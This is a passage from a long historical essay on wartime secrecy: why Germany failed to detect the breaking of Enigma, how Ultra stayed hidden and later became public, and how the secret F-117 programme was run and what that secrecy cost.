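| Plugboard tested by circuit | 614 million |
| Same reflector and fourth rotor all month | 154 million |
| Habits in choosing rotor orders | 77 million |
| Short signals only: fourth rotor adds nothing | 3 million |

The codebreakers still needed a crib, and the Germans supplied plenty. They kept repeating standard phrases and sent almost identical texts in different keys, which the study considers their worst offence. The navy's general regulations for Enigma, published in 1941 and never revised, made no allowance for cryptanalysis and dealt mainly with locking up, accounting for and destroying secret material. At the end of the war, captured German cryptanalysts still insisted that Enigma, "used as we have issued instructions to use it, is unbreakable".

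Germany had people who could have tested Enigma's security. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) describes how the cryptologist Erich Hüttenhain examined a new teleprinter cipher machine in 1939. The army thought the machine was secure, but he found he could solve it from a hundred letters without a crib (known or guessed plaintext). In 1944 the navy finally assigned a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, to study Enigma. Within a few months he showed that a codebreaker could solve it with a crib of 50 letters, according to Meyer, or 25, according to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy*. Frowein received a decoration, and the navy ordered new rotors, but too late for them to matter.

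### Judges with a stake in the answer

*German Naval Communication Intelligence*, by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, shows that the German naval communications service issued the navy's ciphers, looked after their security and ran its radio intelligence. When Dönitz asked Maertens whether the enemy was reading Enigma, he was therefore asking whether Maertens's own service had failed. The service even took comfort from its inability to break the American naval cipher machine, although this did not show that Enigma was secure.

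The army's cryptologists were more critical. In 1944 they studied the navy's Enigma procedures and called them "totally inadequate from the point of view of security". But the two services rarely worked together on such questions. Weierud and Zabell count six major German cryptologic organisations that cooperated little with one another, and they note that the navy's had relatively few mathematicians.

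The evidence was just as scattered. Meyer thinks the navy's high command did not know about the Polish decrypts, although he reports that its representatives attended some of the later interrogations of Poles. The armed forces' cipher bureau did not know about the agent in Washington, because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted the sharing of secrets. Anyone who had seen both the decrypts and the agent's information would have known that Enigma had been broken once and that a well-placed source said it was happening again.

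German officials also delayed improving Enigma because they still considered it secure. A rotor with adjustable notches, which would have made the machine's movement much less regular, was ready for production in February 1943, but they put off a decision on it. They eventually ordered 12,000 of the rotors, which were nearing completion when the war ended.

### The fourth rotor

Although the Germans misunderstood the danger, their precautions could still seriously disrupt Allied codebreaking. In February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats adopted a fourth rotor, which sat beside a new, thinner reflector. The rotor did not turn during a message, but the operator could set it to any of 26 positions. This multiplied the search by 26, and Bletchley's bombes had been designed for three rotors. According to NSA's *Battle of the Atlantic*, the Allies began reading U-boat traffic again in December, about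 ten months later.

The new machine's compatibility with older ones helped the Allies recover. Its extra rotor and reflector acted exactly like the old reflector in one position, so that it could still exchange messages with older machines. This let Allied codebreakers work out the new wiring before they captured an example. Short signals could still be solved as three-rotor messages, and Bletchley was able to start reading the traffic again with the help of the captured weather codebook.

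The damage the blackout did is harder to measure. Two out of three convoys escaped detection in August and September 1942, when Bletchley could not read the U-boat traffic, but fewer than half did in the first five months of 1943, when it often could. The number of U-boats on patrol and the Allied defences also changed between the two periods, so these figures do not show that Ultra was useless. In 1943, losses were far lower in January and February, when Bletchley read the traffic almost without interruption, than in March, when it could read none of it for days.

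Stummel later gave U-boats individual keys, so that capturing one set of settings would reveal little. Weapons and Warfare reports that by February 1945 these keys carried practically all of U-boat Command's operational traffic, and that Bletchley had solved only three of them, for brief periods. Before its Ardennes offensive in December 1944, the army kept radio silence and sent the operational orders by courier, leaving the Allies nothing to decrypt.

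### The Allies were slow too

While the Allies were reading Enigma, the B-Dienst was reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and Americans used for convoys. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* lists at least 39 confirmed or presumed cases of this in U-boat messages from January to June 1943. On the night of 18 February, U-boat Command rearranged three groups of submarines within half an hour to catch convoy ON 166, which had just received orders to change course. In March, before any submarine had sighted convoy HX 229, it suddenly sent a patrol line east at high speed, the day after the Allies had told the convoy to turn east.

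In February, the American codebreakers reported their fears that Germany was reading an Allied cipher. To prove it, they had to match a German message to an Allied one, but they had no access to the orders sent to convoys until May. They decrypted a crucial German message by using the German for "an expected convoy" as a crib. The message put convoy HX 237 within two miles of the position that an escort had radioed for the same moment. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June.

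The British were slower still. According to Weapons and Warfare, they learned from Enigma decrypts in December 1942 that the Germans were reading the cipher. Bletchley had devised a stronger system by 1941, but it did not reach the whole US Navy until January 1944. The Admiralty had also reasoned much as the German navy did, taking the fact that the North African landings surprised the enemy as a sign that its ciphers were safe.

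*Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* attributes the Allies' delay in replacing a major cipher partly to a natural reluctance to do so without proof that it had been broken. Nobody seemed to know how many times the Allies had sent a given message or in which systems, and there may have been no complete file. The Germans were similarly reluctant to replace Enigma, and they had weaker evidence that it had been broken because they were not reading the Allies' most secret messages.

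### Allied discipline and German error

German rules, like Allied ones, required officers to paraphrase urgent decrypts and conceal the source, but U-boat Command radioed exact convoy positions to its submarines. OP-20-G thought that if the Germans had followed their rules more strictly, it might have been impossible to prove that they were reading Allied messages. The Allies usually disguised what they knew, so the Germans never obtained comparable evidence that Enigma was broken. Maertens even used Allied statements about direction-finding to argue that Enigma was secure.

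But Allied discipline explains only why the Germans lacked proof. Evidence still reached them from the Polish decrypts, the warning from Washington and the suspicious losses in the Indian Ocean. Meyer objects to treating Ultra's survival as proof that Allied security doctrine worked, because the Germans learned a good deal and still failed to act effectively.

Ultra therefore survived more because of German error than Allied discipline. The Germans had enough reason to test Enigma seriously by 1940, and overwhelming reason by August 1943. They could have tested it without discovering anything about the Allies, and Frowein needed only a few months. If the navy had given him the job in 1941 and acted on his answer, cover flights probably could not have saved Ultra.

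## How Ultra became public

German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure, but the Allies nearly revealed their codebreaking themselves, first in a newspaper and then during an American election. Both incidents concerned Japanese codes, though a public dispute about any broken code could have led Germany to examine its own more closely.

### The Chicago Tribune and Midway

On 7 June 1942, just after the battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance. The paper named Japanese warships and described how the fleet was divided. Navy analysts soon matched these details, including the mistakes, to Admiral Nimitz's secret message of 31 May, which drew on decrypts. *Secrecy and Leaks* (Prados, 2017) reconstructs the affair from grand jury records that stayed sealed until December 2016.

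The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had survived the sinking of the carrier *Lexington* and travelled home on a navy transport that had received Nimitz's message. He first told the navy he had overheard officers talking about the Japanese ships, but that afternoon he came back and said he had found a list on a table while packing. His editor had added the most dangerous part of the story, the attribution to naval intelligence in Washington.

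President Roosevelt and his navy secretary wanted action, but the legal case was weak. Johnston had never signed a promise to submit his articles to the censors, and the censorship code did not forbid naming enemy warships. The Espionage Act required proof that he intended to harm the United States, and its wording referred to handing over documents, not information. The special prosecutor advised in July that convictions were doubtful. On 7 August the attorney general nevertheless announced that a grand jury would hear the case in Chicago.

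Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, then refused to let any naval intelligence officer testify. He expected a trial to keep the leak in the news and give Japan more chances to notice it. Without that testimony, the jurors never learned why the article mattered, and they declined to indict anyone.

By then the prosecution was probably a bigger risk to the secret than the article. Time's *The Press*, published as the grand jury was about to meet, pointed out that the *Tribune* had obviously revealed nothing by telling the Japanese where their own ships were, and that the government would not say what the secret was. An attentive reader could infer that the secret was how the Navy had known where the ships were. Japan apparently did not, since American codebreakers could still read Admiral Yamamoto's timetable ten months after the story appeared.

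### Marshall's letters to Dewey

In September 1944 Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York, was running for president against Roosevelt, and the disaster at Pearl Harbor had become a political issue. The best evidence about it was that the United States had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack. General Marshall feared the campaign would make this public, so he sent Colonel Carter Clarke to Dewey's temporary headquarters in Tulsa, Oklahoma. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Clarke would not say who had sent him and agreed only to write the name down and seal it in an envelope for Dewey.

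In his first letter, dated 25 September and since released by the NSA, Marshall asked Dewey to stop reading unless he would promise to keep the rest secret. Dewey refused because he thought he already knew some of it and could not believe that a general would write to a presidential candidate without the president's knowledge. Two days later Marshall wrote again, this time asking Dewey to keep secret only what he did not already know or later learn from someone else. He also gave his word that Roosevelt knew nothing of the approach.

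The letters then set out what the United States stood to lose. Japan was still using the codes it had used in 1941. The main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe was the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, Baron Oshima, who reported his conversations with Hitler to Tokyo. The navy had used decrypts to concentrate its few ships at Midway and to choose where its submarines should wait for convoys.

Marshall also had an example of how quickly such a source could be lost. Agents of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan became suspicious because of the search, not because of any use of the decrypts, and changed its military attachés' code worldwide. More than a year later, the Americans still could not read the new code.

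Dewey kept quiet. Marshall believed that Dewey had been planning to use the information in public, according to a memo by Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins described in the Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR ‘hated’ foe Thomas Dewey*. If so, Marshall protected the secret by explaining it to a man with a strong motive to reveal it, though he could not know what Dewey would have done without the letters.

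The congressional committee investigating Pearl Harbor had released the letter by December 1945, according to a newspaper report from that month in the Papers Past archive. The version in the committee's printed record, which the NSA later copied, says that the Americans had gone on to master "other codes, German as well as Japanese". A sentence about broken German codes was therefore in print within months of the war's end, but it did not mention Enigma, and historians drew no conclusions from it for almost thirty years.

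### A secret lost to an ally

While the Allies were hiding Ultra from Germany, John Cairncross, a British civil servant who worked at Bletchley for part of the war, was passing decrypts to the Soviet Union. He wrote in his autobiography that he had once tried to stop spying because he believed Britain would not deliberately withhold such information from an ally. According to EBSCO's *John Cairncross*, he started again when he found that it did. Cairncross was defending himself, and his explanation does not cover everything he passed on. He also told the Soviets what Britain knew about Soviet ciphers, which did not help them fight Germany.

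The decrypts may have had a large effect in the summer of 1943. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* quotes *The Mitrokhin Archive*, which credits his German air force decrypts with enabling Soviet attacks on German airfields that destroyed more than 500 aircraft around the time of the battle of Kursk. A letter in The New York Review of Books disputes the stronger claim that the Soviets could have lost the battle without him. KGB files list 5,832 documents from Cairncross between 1941 and 1945, but he held several government posts in those years, so many of the documents cannot have been decrypts. Moscow also distrusted most of his material until 1943.

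Britain did not know he was passing material to the Soviets, so it could not control how they used it or hold them to the second-source rule. The source survived this too, and Germany went on trusting Enigma.

Cairncross confessed to MI5, Britain's security service, in 1964. The government covered up the confession, according to the Society of Antiquaries of Scotland, and he was publicly accused only in 1990, by the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky.

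### The decision to keep Ultra from historians

British officials began planning for peacetime secrecy before the war ended. They could burn or lock away their own records, but in the summer of 1944 German and Italian papers were turning up in abandoned headquarters and embassies all over Europe. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) shows that officials worried that a historian who compared the two sides' documents would see the Allies reacting to German decisions faster than any spy could have reported them.

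GCHQ, as the codebreaking organisation became known, pressed hardest for silence and gave two reasons. It wanted to use the same methods against "future enemies". It also feared that Germans who learned of Ultra would say they had not been "well and fairly beaten", as many had said after 1918, when the legend that the army had been betrayed helped the far right. On 31 July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brought together the heads of British intelligence, told the chiefs of staff that Ultra's existence should "NEVER be disclosed".

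The public would want a history of the war, so locking up the files would not have been enough to keep the secret. The government therefore ran what Aldrich calls "the last deception operation of the Second World War". It told its official historians the secret and had them sign a promise to hide it. Other officials checked the historians' manuscripts and the memoirs of ministers and generals.

Churchill wanted to print the text of his wartime telegrams in his history of the war. GCHQ worried that the Russians could match the printed words to enciphered telegrams they had intercepted at the time, and use the match to help break other British messages sent on the same day. Menzies, the intelligence chief, raised this with Churchill over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was unimpressed, but he agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

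Keeping Ultra secret took constant work. In 1958 GCHQ discovered that a Cabinet Office historian had sent an American colleague some of Churchill's papers without realising that they contained Enigma material, according to Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025). In 1968 Donald McLachlan had to remove every reference to Ultra from his book on naval intelligence, which went on sale with asterisks in place of the cuts. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield, who probably knew about Ultra, had come closest to a public warning in the 1950s, when he wrote that governments press on historians "the key to all the drawers but one" and spread the belief that the last drawer contains nothing important.

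The argument about German opinion was a serious reason for secrecy in 1945, when Germany was in ruins and its politics were impossible to predict. It had much less force in 1958, when officials were still repeating it. The argument about future enemies was weaker than officials knew, because the most obvious one, the Soviet Union, had already received decrypts from Cairncross. The Pearl Harbor inquiry had also made public that the Americans had built a copy of a Japanese cipher machine and read its messages. Secrecy could still hide how much the Allies had read, and that they had broken a type of machine that other countries might trust.

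### Did Britain sell Enigmas to other countries?

A popular explanation for the long silence is that Britain collected Enigma machines after the war and sold or gave them to countries that did not know it could read Enigma messages. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, made this claim in his December 1974 *New York Times* review of Winterbotham's book. Kahn (1974) introduced it with "It seems" and only presumed that Britain could still read the machine's messages in 1950. Aldrich says that African and other governments used Enigmas until the machines wore out in the 1970s, but his source is a 2002 talk by Kahn, so both accounts come from Kahn.

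Nobody has named a buyer, a date or a model for the Enigmas that Britain is said to have sold to third world countries. ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* reports that Mark Baldwin, a British expert on Enigma, found several books that repeat the story but no evidence for it in any of them. The many Enigma specialists he asked at a meeting could cite 30 machines that ended up in Israel and one from Argentina. The article also notes that machines from Africa or the Middle East almost never appear in museums or at auction, even though collectors now pay so much for them.

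The same article questions whether Britain could have read post-war Enigma, since Churchill supposedly had the bombes destroyed. This objection is weaker because, according to War History Online's *Code-Breaking Machines Were Not Destroyed After WWII As Previously Believed*, GCHQ documents show that the agency kept 50 bombes and 20 Enigmas until 1959.

One well-documented case of post-war reading also involved no sale. The East German police kept using Enigma in Berlin into the mid-1950s, and the United States read their messages until 1956. An NSA historian's note, reprinted in Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025), describes the contents as fire reports and minor arrests. The analysts could not understand why this traffic had such high priority. The historian guesses that their superiors were watching for any sign that the East Germans had noticed the tunnel the West was digging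 under Berlin to tap telephone cables.

Britain and the United States clearly had an interest in other states continuing to trust machines like Enigma. Even after the secret was out, the American cryptologist Louis Tordella warned in a review of Winterbotham's book that "lucrative targets" might now have second thoughts about their ciphers and improve them. His review was classified secret until 1996. Britain may have resold the machines to other states, but this is unproven. Having an interest in their misplaced trust is not evidence that Britain sold them the machines, and the reasons Aldrich found in the papers of 1945 do not include any such plan.

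### From Warsaw to *The Ultra Secret*

The first book on the breaking of Enigma was published in Warsaw in 1967. In it, Władysław Kozaczuk described the Polish successes of the 1930s, but he wrote in Polish and hardly anyone abroad noticed. In the same year, Kahn published *The Codebreakers*, a huge history of codebreaking. It reported that the Soviets had read Enigma by 1942, but it did not credit the Western Allies with doing so.

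Gustave Bertrand's 1973 memoir confirmed the Polish story and went much further. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, writes that the memoir left Winterbotham little to reveal, and that British and American readers ignored it because it was in French. They also overlooked the memoirs of the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, even though these were in English and, according to GlobalSpec's *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, also disclosed the breaking of Enigma in 1973.

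By this time the British government was moving towards disclosure for its own reasons. In 1968 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who had risen high in the Secret Intelligence Service, published memoirs that made his old colleagues look incompetent. Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, and Dick White, who oversaw British intelligence, wanted an official history that would restore its reputation. They proposed that it describe what intelligence had achieved but not how. GCHQ feared that one history would create demand for more, and the Secret Intelligence Service objected to any mention of itself. The prime minister, Edward Heath, nevertheless approved the project in February 1971.

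Officials had also planned to release some codebreaking records soon after the government's other wartime files, due to open in 1972. So when F. W. Winterbotham, the air force officer who had organised the Special Liaison Units, wrote his own account, the government was mainly deciding when and how to disclose Ultra, rather than whether to. According to Schaefer (2024), in *The Rush to Transparency*, the government decided in 1974 to acquiesce in Winterbotham's book and to release the decrypts with relatively few exceptions. Aldrich adds that the journalist Anthony Cave Brown was close to publishing the story anyway. With a rival book coming and two foreign accounts already in print, the secret was unlikely to last much longer, so the government lost little by letting Winterbotham publish first.

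*The Ultra Secret* caused a sensation and was full of mistakes. Winterbotham had no technical knowledge and relied mostly on memory. He credited the original solution of Enigma to information from a Polish factory worker. Kahn complained that this denied the Polish mathematicians credit for one of the great achievements in the history of codebreaking. Winterbotham also wrongly thought the Japanese navy used Enigma. In *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, Tordella adds that the book describes a single decrypting device, when Britain had almost two hundred bombes by 1944 and the Americans had more than a hundred. Tordella was relieved that the book was so bad, because a better one would have helped foreign cipher experts more.

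Some veterans were angry for a different reason. Norman Rodgers had served in Special Liaison Units from North Africa to Germany and had told his family only that he did intelligence work for the air force. His son, writing for the photography website Macfilos, recalls "much discontent" among people who had kept the secret for three decades and then saw one of their own chiefs publish it. One family's recollection does not show how widespread the feeling was. The book was a relief to a reader who commented on the article, because it finally allowed her parents to tell her what they had done.

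The official history by Hinsley and his colleagues appeared in five volumes between 1979 and 1990. Margaret Thatcher's government held back two of them, on deception and on MI5, for most of a decade. GCHQ released large quantities of other wartime papers in the 1990s. Disclosure helped the agency. John Ferris, its authorised historian, writes that the "cult of Bletchley" protected GCHQ more than secrecy ever had (quoted in The National's *Bletchley Park's contribution to Britain's Second World War effort overstated*).

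### Why thousands of people kept quiet

Anyone who talked risked prosecution, but well-connected men risked less than former clerks or bombe operators, who had no powerful friends. In 1950 Duff Cooper, a former minister, published a thinly fictionalised account of a secret wartime deception and was not prosecuted. Ewen Montagu, who had run the operation, used this to force the government to let him publish too, though without mentioning Ultra. When MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service wanted J. C. Masterman prosecuted over his book on double agents, the foreign secretary, who had studied at Masterman's Oxford college, refused to lock up "the best amateur spin bowler in England".

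Most veterans also had little to tell. Wartime rules had limited what each person knew, and recipients had burned their messages, so a veteran who talked could prove nothing. Long habit kept them quiet too. Rodgers's son thinks that by the time his father was free to speak, he no longer really wanted to.

These are good reasons, but they cannot explain a perfect silence. According to *Macfilos*, about 8,000 people were involved. If each had the same small, independent chance of giving the secret away in any year, that chance would have to be about one in 335,000 for the group to have even odds of keeping the secret for 29 years. It is much more likely that some people did talk and nobody took notice.

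The British had hidden Ultra so well that the truth about it seemed absurd. Deutsch recalls that books and articles, usually French or German, had occasionally claimed that the Allies had read Enigma, but they included so much doubtful material that historians dismissed it all. Even in 1974, the military historian Max Hastings turned down a literary editor's offer to review *The Ultra Secret* without reading the book, because it sounded like "sensationalist nonsense". During the war, German investigators had been just as ready to dismiss what Polish prisoners told them.

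### What the silence cost

For almost thirty years, historians' accounts of Allied victories left out Ultra, which was one of the causes. In Tunisia in 1943, for example, Montgomery received Rommel's detailed plan for his attack at Medenine the evening before the battle, at about the same time as Rommel's own superior did. A historian who did not know this would naturally credit Montgomery's foresight. Trend's committee admitted in 1969 that the government's official histories were "misleading" because they left out intelligence. Soldiers learned from the same books, and when Rodgers's son studied El Alamein and the Normandy landings as an officer cadet in the late 1960s, the lessons did not include Ultra.

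The files were still closed in 1974, so the first popular accounts of Ultra relied on memory or hearsay. Errors such as the Coventry story spread before anyone could check them.

Many codebreakers died before receiving public credit, and the official history did not name individuals. The intelligence agencies had insisted on this, and it also reduced the risk of libel suits. The same *Macfilos* reader says her mother eventually received a badge with the words "We also served" and a letter from Gordon Brown, who became prime minister in 2007. Alastair Denniston, who led the codebreakers between the wars, was the only head of the organisation not to receive a knighthood, as Coldspur points out. Secrecy does not explain this, because the others were knighted while their work was just as secret. The Poles fared worst, because even their allies did not know what they had done. Gordon Welchman,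 whose improvement made the bombe much faster, did not realise until 1981 how much he owed to Marian Rejewski.

Secrecy also kept the codebreaking machine Colossus out of histories of computing written before the 1970s. Germany's highest commands used a teleprinter cipher that was more complex than Enigma and that the British called Tunny. The mathematician Max Newman conceived Colossus, an electronic machine, to attack Tunny, and Tommy Flowers developed it at the Post Office's research station in London. An extract from Aldrich's book on GCHQ, published by LitRes, calls it perhaps the first device that deserves the name of computer. Colossus was at work by early 1944, and the government kept some details classified until 2002.

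## How the F-117 was operated in secret, and what that cost

From 1983 to 1988 the US Air Force kept a secret unit of F-117s ready for war but, according to the public record, never sent it into battle. The secrecy burdened the unit's people, hampered their training, and meant that some operations had to do without the F-117.

### The 4450th Tactical Group

In the autumn of 1980 a colonel at Nellis Air Force Base, near Las Vegas, asked Major Alton Whitley, an instructor there, whether he would put off staff college and stay to fly the A-7, an old attack aircraft that the Air Force was retiring. Whitley had to answer before he left the room. He accepted, and learned only months later that he would be flying a stealth aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993).

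He had joined the 4450th Tactical Group. Its commanders told early recruits that they were preparing to test electronics for the A-7, and explained the real mission to them one at a time. Outside the group, the only person at Nellis who knew the truth was the two-star general who ran the weapons centre.

The A-7 was good cover because the unit needed it for training. Its cockpit layout and electronics resembled those planned for the F-117, which had no two-seat training version and at first no simulator. Pilots could also fly the A-7 in daylight. All-Aero's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk*, an unsigned compilation, puts the unit's first fleet at 20 A-7s.

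F-117 pilots also pretended to be flying A-7s. They used A-7 call signs when they spoke to air traffic controllers, according to PhotoRecon's *The First Nighthawks*. In civilian airspace, the F-117 carried reflectors that made it visible on radar and a transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers, that gave the code of an A-7. Controllers saw what appeared to be an ordinary aircraft on a training flight.

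The unit flew from Tonopah Test Range, a nearly abandoned wartime airfield about 130 miles northwest of Las Vegas. Contractors' airliners flew most of the base's 2,500 people in from Nellis on Monday mornings and back on Friday afternoons. HarpGamer's *Nighthawk Memories* describes how the staff adjusted to night work for a few days, then went home to families who kept daytime hours.

The pilots' families did not know where they had been. For five years, Whitley's wife knew only that he left early on Monday and returned on Friday. She first heard of the aircraft on the television news of 10 November 1988. Whitley, the first man in the unit to have flown it, was sitting beside her and could only nod. The father of another pilot, Major Ross Mulhare, told reporters that his son had to take a lie-detector test every three months to show that he had not told anyone, even his wife, about his work.

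Until late 1988 the unit flew the F-117 only at night. Whitley first flew one on 15 October 1982, alone at night, and the other early pilots had to make their first flights the same way. The Air Force therefore began with very experienced pilots, but as more aircraft arrived it had to bring in younger ones.

### Money and practice

All-Aero puts the cost of rebuilding Tonopah at more than $295 million, enough to buy about seven F-117s at $42.6 million each. Secrecy does not account for all of that, because the aircraft would have needed a base anyway and, according to Jalopnik's *Keeping Stealth Stealthy*, Tonopah also housed another secret unit, which flew Soviet-built fighters. But a unit at an existing base would not have needed a fleet of airliners to carry its personnel to work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that by November 1988 the Defense Department had decided it could no longer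 justify spending so much to keep the whole programme hidden.

Pilots also flew the F-117 for less than 10 hours a month in the first few years, compared with 15 to 20 after the government acknowledged it. Some of the difference came from a shortage of aircraft, since the unit had only ten when it became operational in October 1983. But the rule against flying in daylight made the shortage worse by keeping each aircraft grounded during the day. Flying the A-7 kept the pilots' general skills sharp but taught them little about how the F-117 handled.

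Secrecy did have one advantage for the aircraft's developers. Whitley abandoned several take-offs before his first flight because of hydraulic or computer faults, and no reporters or officials were there to ridicule the delays or press him to hurry.

The unit could not practise with the rest of the Air Force in the usual way. PhotoRecon reports that F-117 pilots could fly bombing missions, real or simulated, only inside the Nellis ranges, because someone might see the aircraft anywhere else. The 37th Fighter Wing's official *History and Lineage of the F-117A Stealth Fighter Organizations* (1991) says the aircraft first deployed to another American base in late June 1990. By then the F-117 had been operational for almost seven years.

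According to the same history, the 37th flew F-4s in California before it took over the F-117 in 1989, and took part in nearly every major Tactical Air Command exercise. The history credits the 4450th with passing inspections over the same period but mentions no joint exercises. A short unit history can leave things out, and All-Aero repeats rumours of training deployments to Britain and elsewhere. But a secret aircraft could hardly have joined a large exercise without many more people learning of it.

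Staff officers who did not know that the F-117 existed could not ask for it, or work out which targets it should hit so that other aircraft could follow. By contrast, a field commander without access to Ultra could still carry out an order based on it. Even after the F-117's existence was no longer an official secret, the Air Force did not give its refuelling data to the tanker crews who refuelled F-117s on the first stage of their flight to the Persian Gulf in 1990.

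### The crashes of July 1986 and October 1987

At 1:13 a.m. on 11 July 1986, Mulhare took off from Tonopah on a training flight over California. He had more than 50 hours in the F-117, but had told a fellow pilot that he was increasingly tired and "just couldn't shake it". At 1:44 he cancelled his flight plan with the controllers in Los Angeles, and a minute later his aircraft disappeared from their radar. It had hit a hillside near Bakersfield, killing him.

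*When the Classified Crashes…*, on the aviation history site Check-Six, describes the Air Force's mishap report. Investigators worked out from the crater and scattered parts that the aircraft had dived at high speed, probably at about 60 degrees. The engines were running, the aircraft was not tumbling, and Mulhare had not tried to eject. They gave the probable cause as "controlled flight into terrain", the standard term for a pilot flying a working aircraft into the ground.

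According to The X-Hunters' *F-117A Accident*, investigators surmised that the pilot became disoriented while turning southeast, because he could see nothing outside that showed which way was up. The same account adds that the F-117's speed and attitude instruments did not work properly above the speed of sound. If the dive took him past that speed, he could hardly have recovered.

On the night of 14 October 1987, Major Michael Stewart flew into gently sloping desert near Tonopah and was killed. He had made no distress call, and All-Aero reports that investigators found no mechanical cause. It suggests fatigue as a possible explanation, and also disorientation, since there was little or no moonlight on either night.

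How much secrecy contributed is uncertain. The F-117 was built to attack at night, so its pilots would have had to fly on moonless nights even if everyone had known about it. After the plane was publicly acknowledged, combat-ready pilots still made two-thirds of their flights in the dark. But the secret unit flew it only at night and sent newcomers up alone in the dark. Its schedule was also almost the opposite of one designed to avoid fatigue, because its people changed their sleeping hours twice a week and often worked twelve-hour days.

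Mulhare's complaint is evidence that he was tired. The only reason to think Stewart was tired is the lack of another explanation for his crash. Neither account of Mulhare's crash reports that investigators officially blamed fatigue or the unit's schedule. Secrecy probably raised the risk of both accidents, but two crashes are too few to show that it caused either.

### Libya, April 1986

On the night of 14 April 1986, Washington time, American aircraft bombed Libya after an attack on a West Berlin nightclub that the United States blamed on the Libyan government. The F-117 had been operational for two and a half years and seemed well suited to the job, which was to hit a few important targets at night in a defended city.

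According to several accounts, officials considered using the F-117 in the 1986 raid on Libya. *On This Day in 1986 Operation El Dorado Canyon* (The Aviationist, 2020) says that a well-developed plan to use it was dropped at the last minute, partly for fear of losing one over Libya. Defense Media Network also mentions scrapped plans. The most detailed version is *The United States bombing of Lybia*, a page on an F-111 enthusiasts' site. It says that part of the 4450th was on standby, and that Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the mission within an hour of the planned launch because he feared compromising the aircraft. It also says that American commanders in the Mediterranean did not know the F-117 existed.

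None of these accounts names the person who proposed using the F-117 or cites an order or planning document, and they may all be repeating one story. The enthusiasts' page is also careless with dates, calling the 31 months between the raid and the acknowledgement "several more months". The official 1991 history lists Panama as the aircraft's first combat mission and mentions no alert for Libya, though its author may not have been free to discuss one. Someone quite likely did propose the F-117, since it would be odd if the few officials who knew about it hadn't considered it. Weinberger was the obvious person to refuse, but the story of a cancellation within the hour needs better evidence.

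The Air Force sent F-111s from Britain instead, alongside the Navy's carrier aircraft. Time's *In the Dead of the Night* said the F-111 was chosen because its infrared bombing sights made it accurate at night. Reporters could not have known of any stealth alternative. France refused to let the aircraft fly over its territory. *El Dorado Canyon* (Boyne, 1999) gives the round trip with this detour as 6,400 miles, with tankers refuelling other tankers on the way. One F-111 did not return, and both of its crew died.

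The bombing was also less accurate than planners had hoped. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) summarised a New York Times Magazine article in which unnamed sources said that laser guidance had failed on four of nine F-111s and that the bombs aimed at the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had missed.

F-117s might have avoided the loss of the F-111, but they would have had other problems. Libya is more than 6,000 miles from Tonopah, about twice as far as the F-111s flew to reach it. Flying from Britain would have meant taking a secret aircraft to a busy foreign base, when the unit had not yet deployed even to another base in the United States. The F-117's laser guidance could also have failed. Leaving the F-117 out of the raid therefore probably meant losing one aircraft and two lives, and perhaps some accuracy.

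A successful F-117 attack would have been fairly easy to hide, because Libya could not have told a stealth aircraft's bombs from those of the Navy jets attacking the same night. A crash would have been much harder to explain. Libya bought its weapons from the Soviet Union, whose engineers would have been eager to study the wreckage.

### Lebanon and Grenada, 1983

Some stories put the F-117 on alert even earlier. In one, the Air Force prepared it to strike in Lebanon after a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut on 23 October 1983. In another, planners considered using it in the invasion of Grenada two days later. These stories appear to rest only on participants' recollections, and the official history mentions neither.

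Grenada is the less plausible case, because the 4450th became operational on 28 October, three days after the invasion began, and it would have been strange to risk the secret on an island with no serious radar defences. Lebanon is more plausible, because Syria had Soviet-made air defences there and the United States took some weeks to retaliate. When Navy aircraft attacked Syrian positions on 4 December, Syrian forces shot down two of them. But the 4450th was barely ready. *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* (Campbell, 2022) dates its first successful combat readiness inspection to 1985. If somebody did propose the F-117 for Lebanon, commanders had good reason to refuse, secrecy aside.

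### Panama, December 1989

Thirteen months after the acknowledgement, the F-117 first went into combat in Panama, where it hardly needed stealth. According to a declassified Air Force history released by the Department of Defense (1996), Panama had no radar defence network, and planners chose the F-117 for its accuracy. If the stories about Libya are right, the Air Force held the aircraft back from a defended target while it was secret, then used it against an undefended one soon after the acknowledgement. The threshold for using it had fallen because its existence was no longer secret, not because the stakes were higher.

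Six F-117s flew from Tonopah and back, refuelling in the air, but only two attacked. Each was to drop a 2,000-pound bomb on open ground beside a barracks at Rio Hato, to confuse the Panamanian soldiers just before American troops parachuted in. According to All-Aero, the aiming points were about 150 feet from the buildings.

The accounts agree that one bomb missed its aiming point by nearly 1,000 feet, but they differ on why. In All-Aero's version, the lead pilot, Greg Feest, worried that smoke from his bomb would drift across the second target, so he announced on the way in that the two aircraft would swap targets. He then mistook one barracks for the other under low cloud and bombed his original target. The second pilot, Dale Hanner, still following the new plan, aimed his bomb by reference to the first explosion, which put it far to the left. In The Aviationist's *Nighthawks over Panama*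 (2026), Feest hit the spot originally meant for Hanner, who thought they had gone back to the first plan and may also have had the wrong coordinates.

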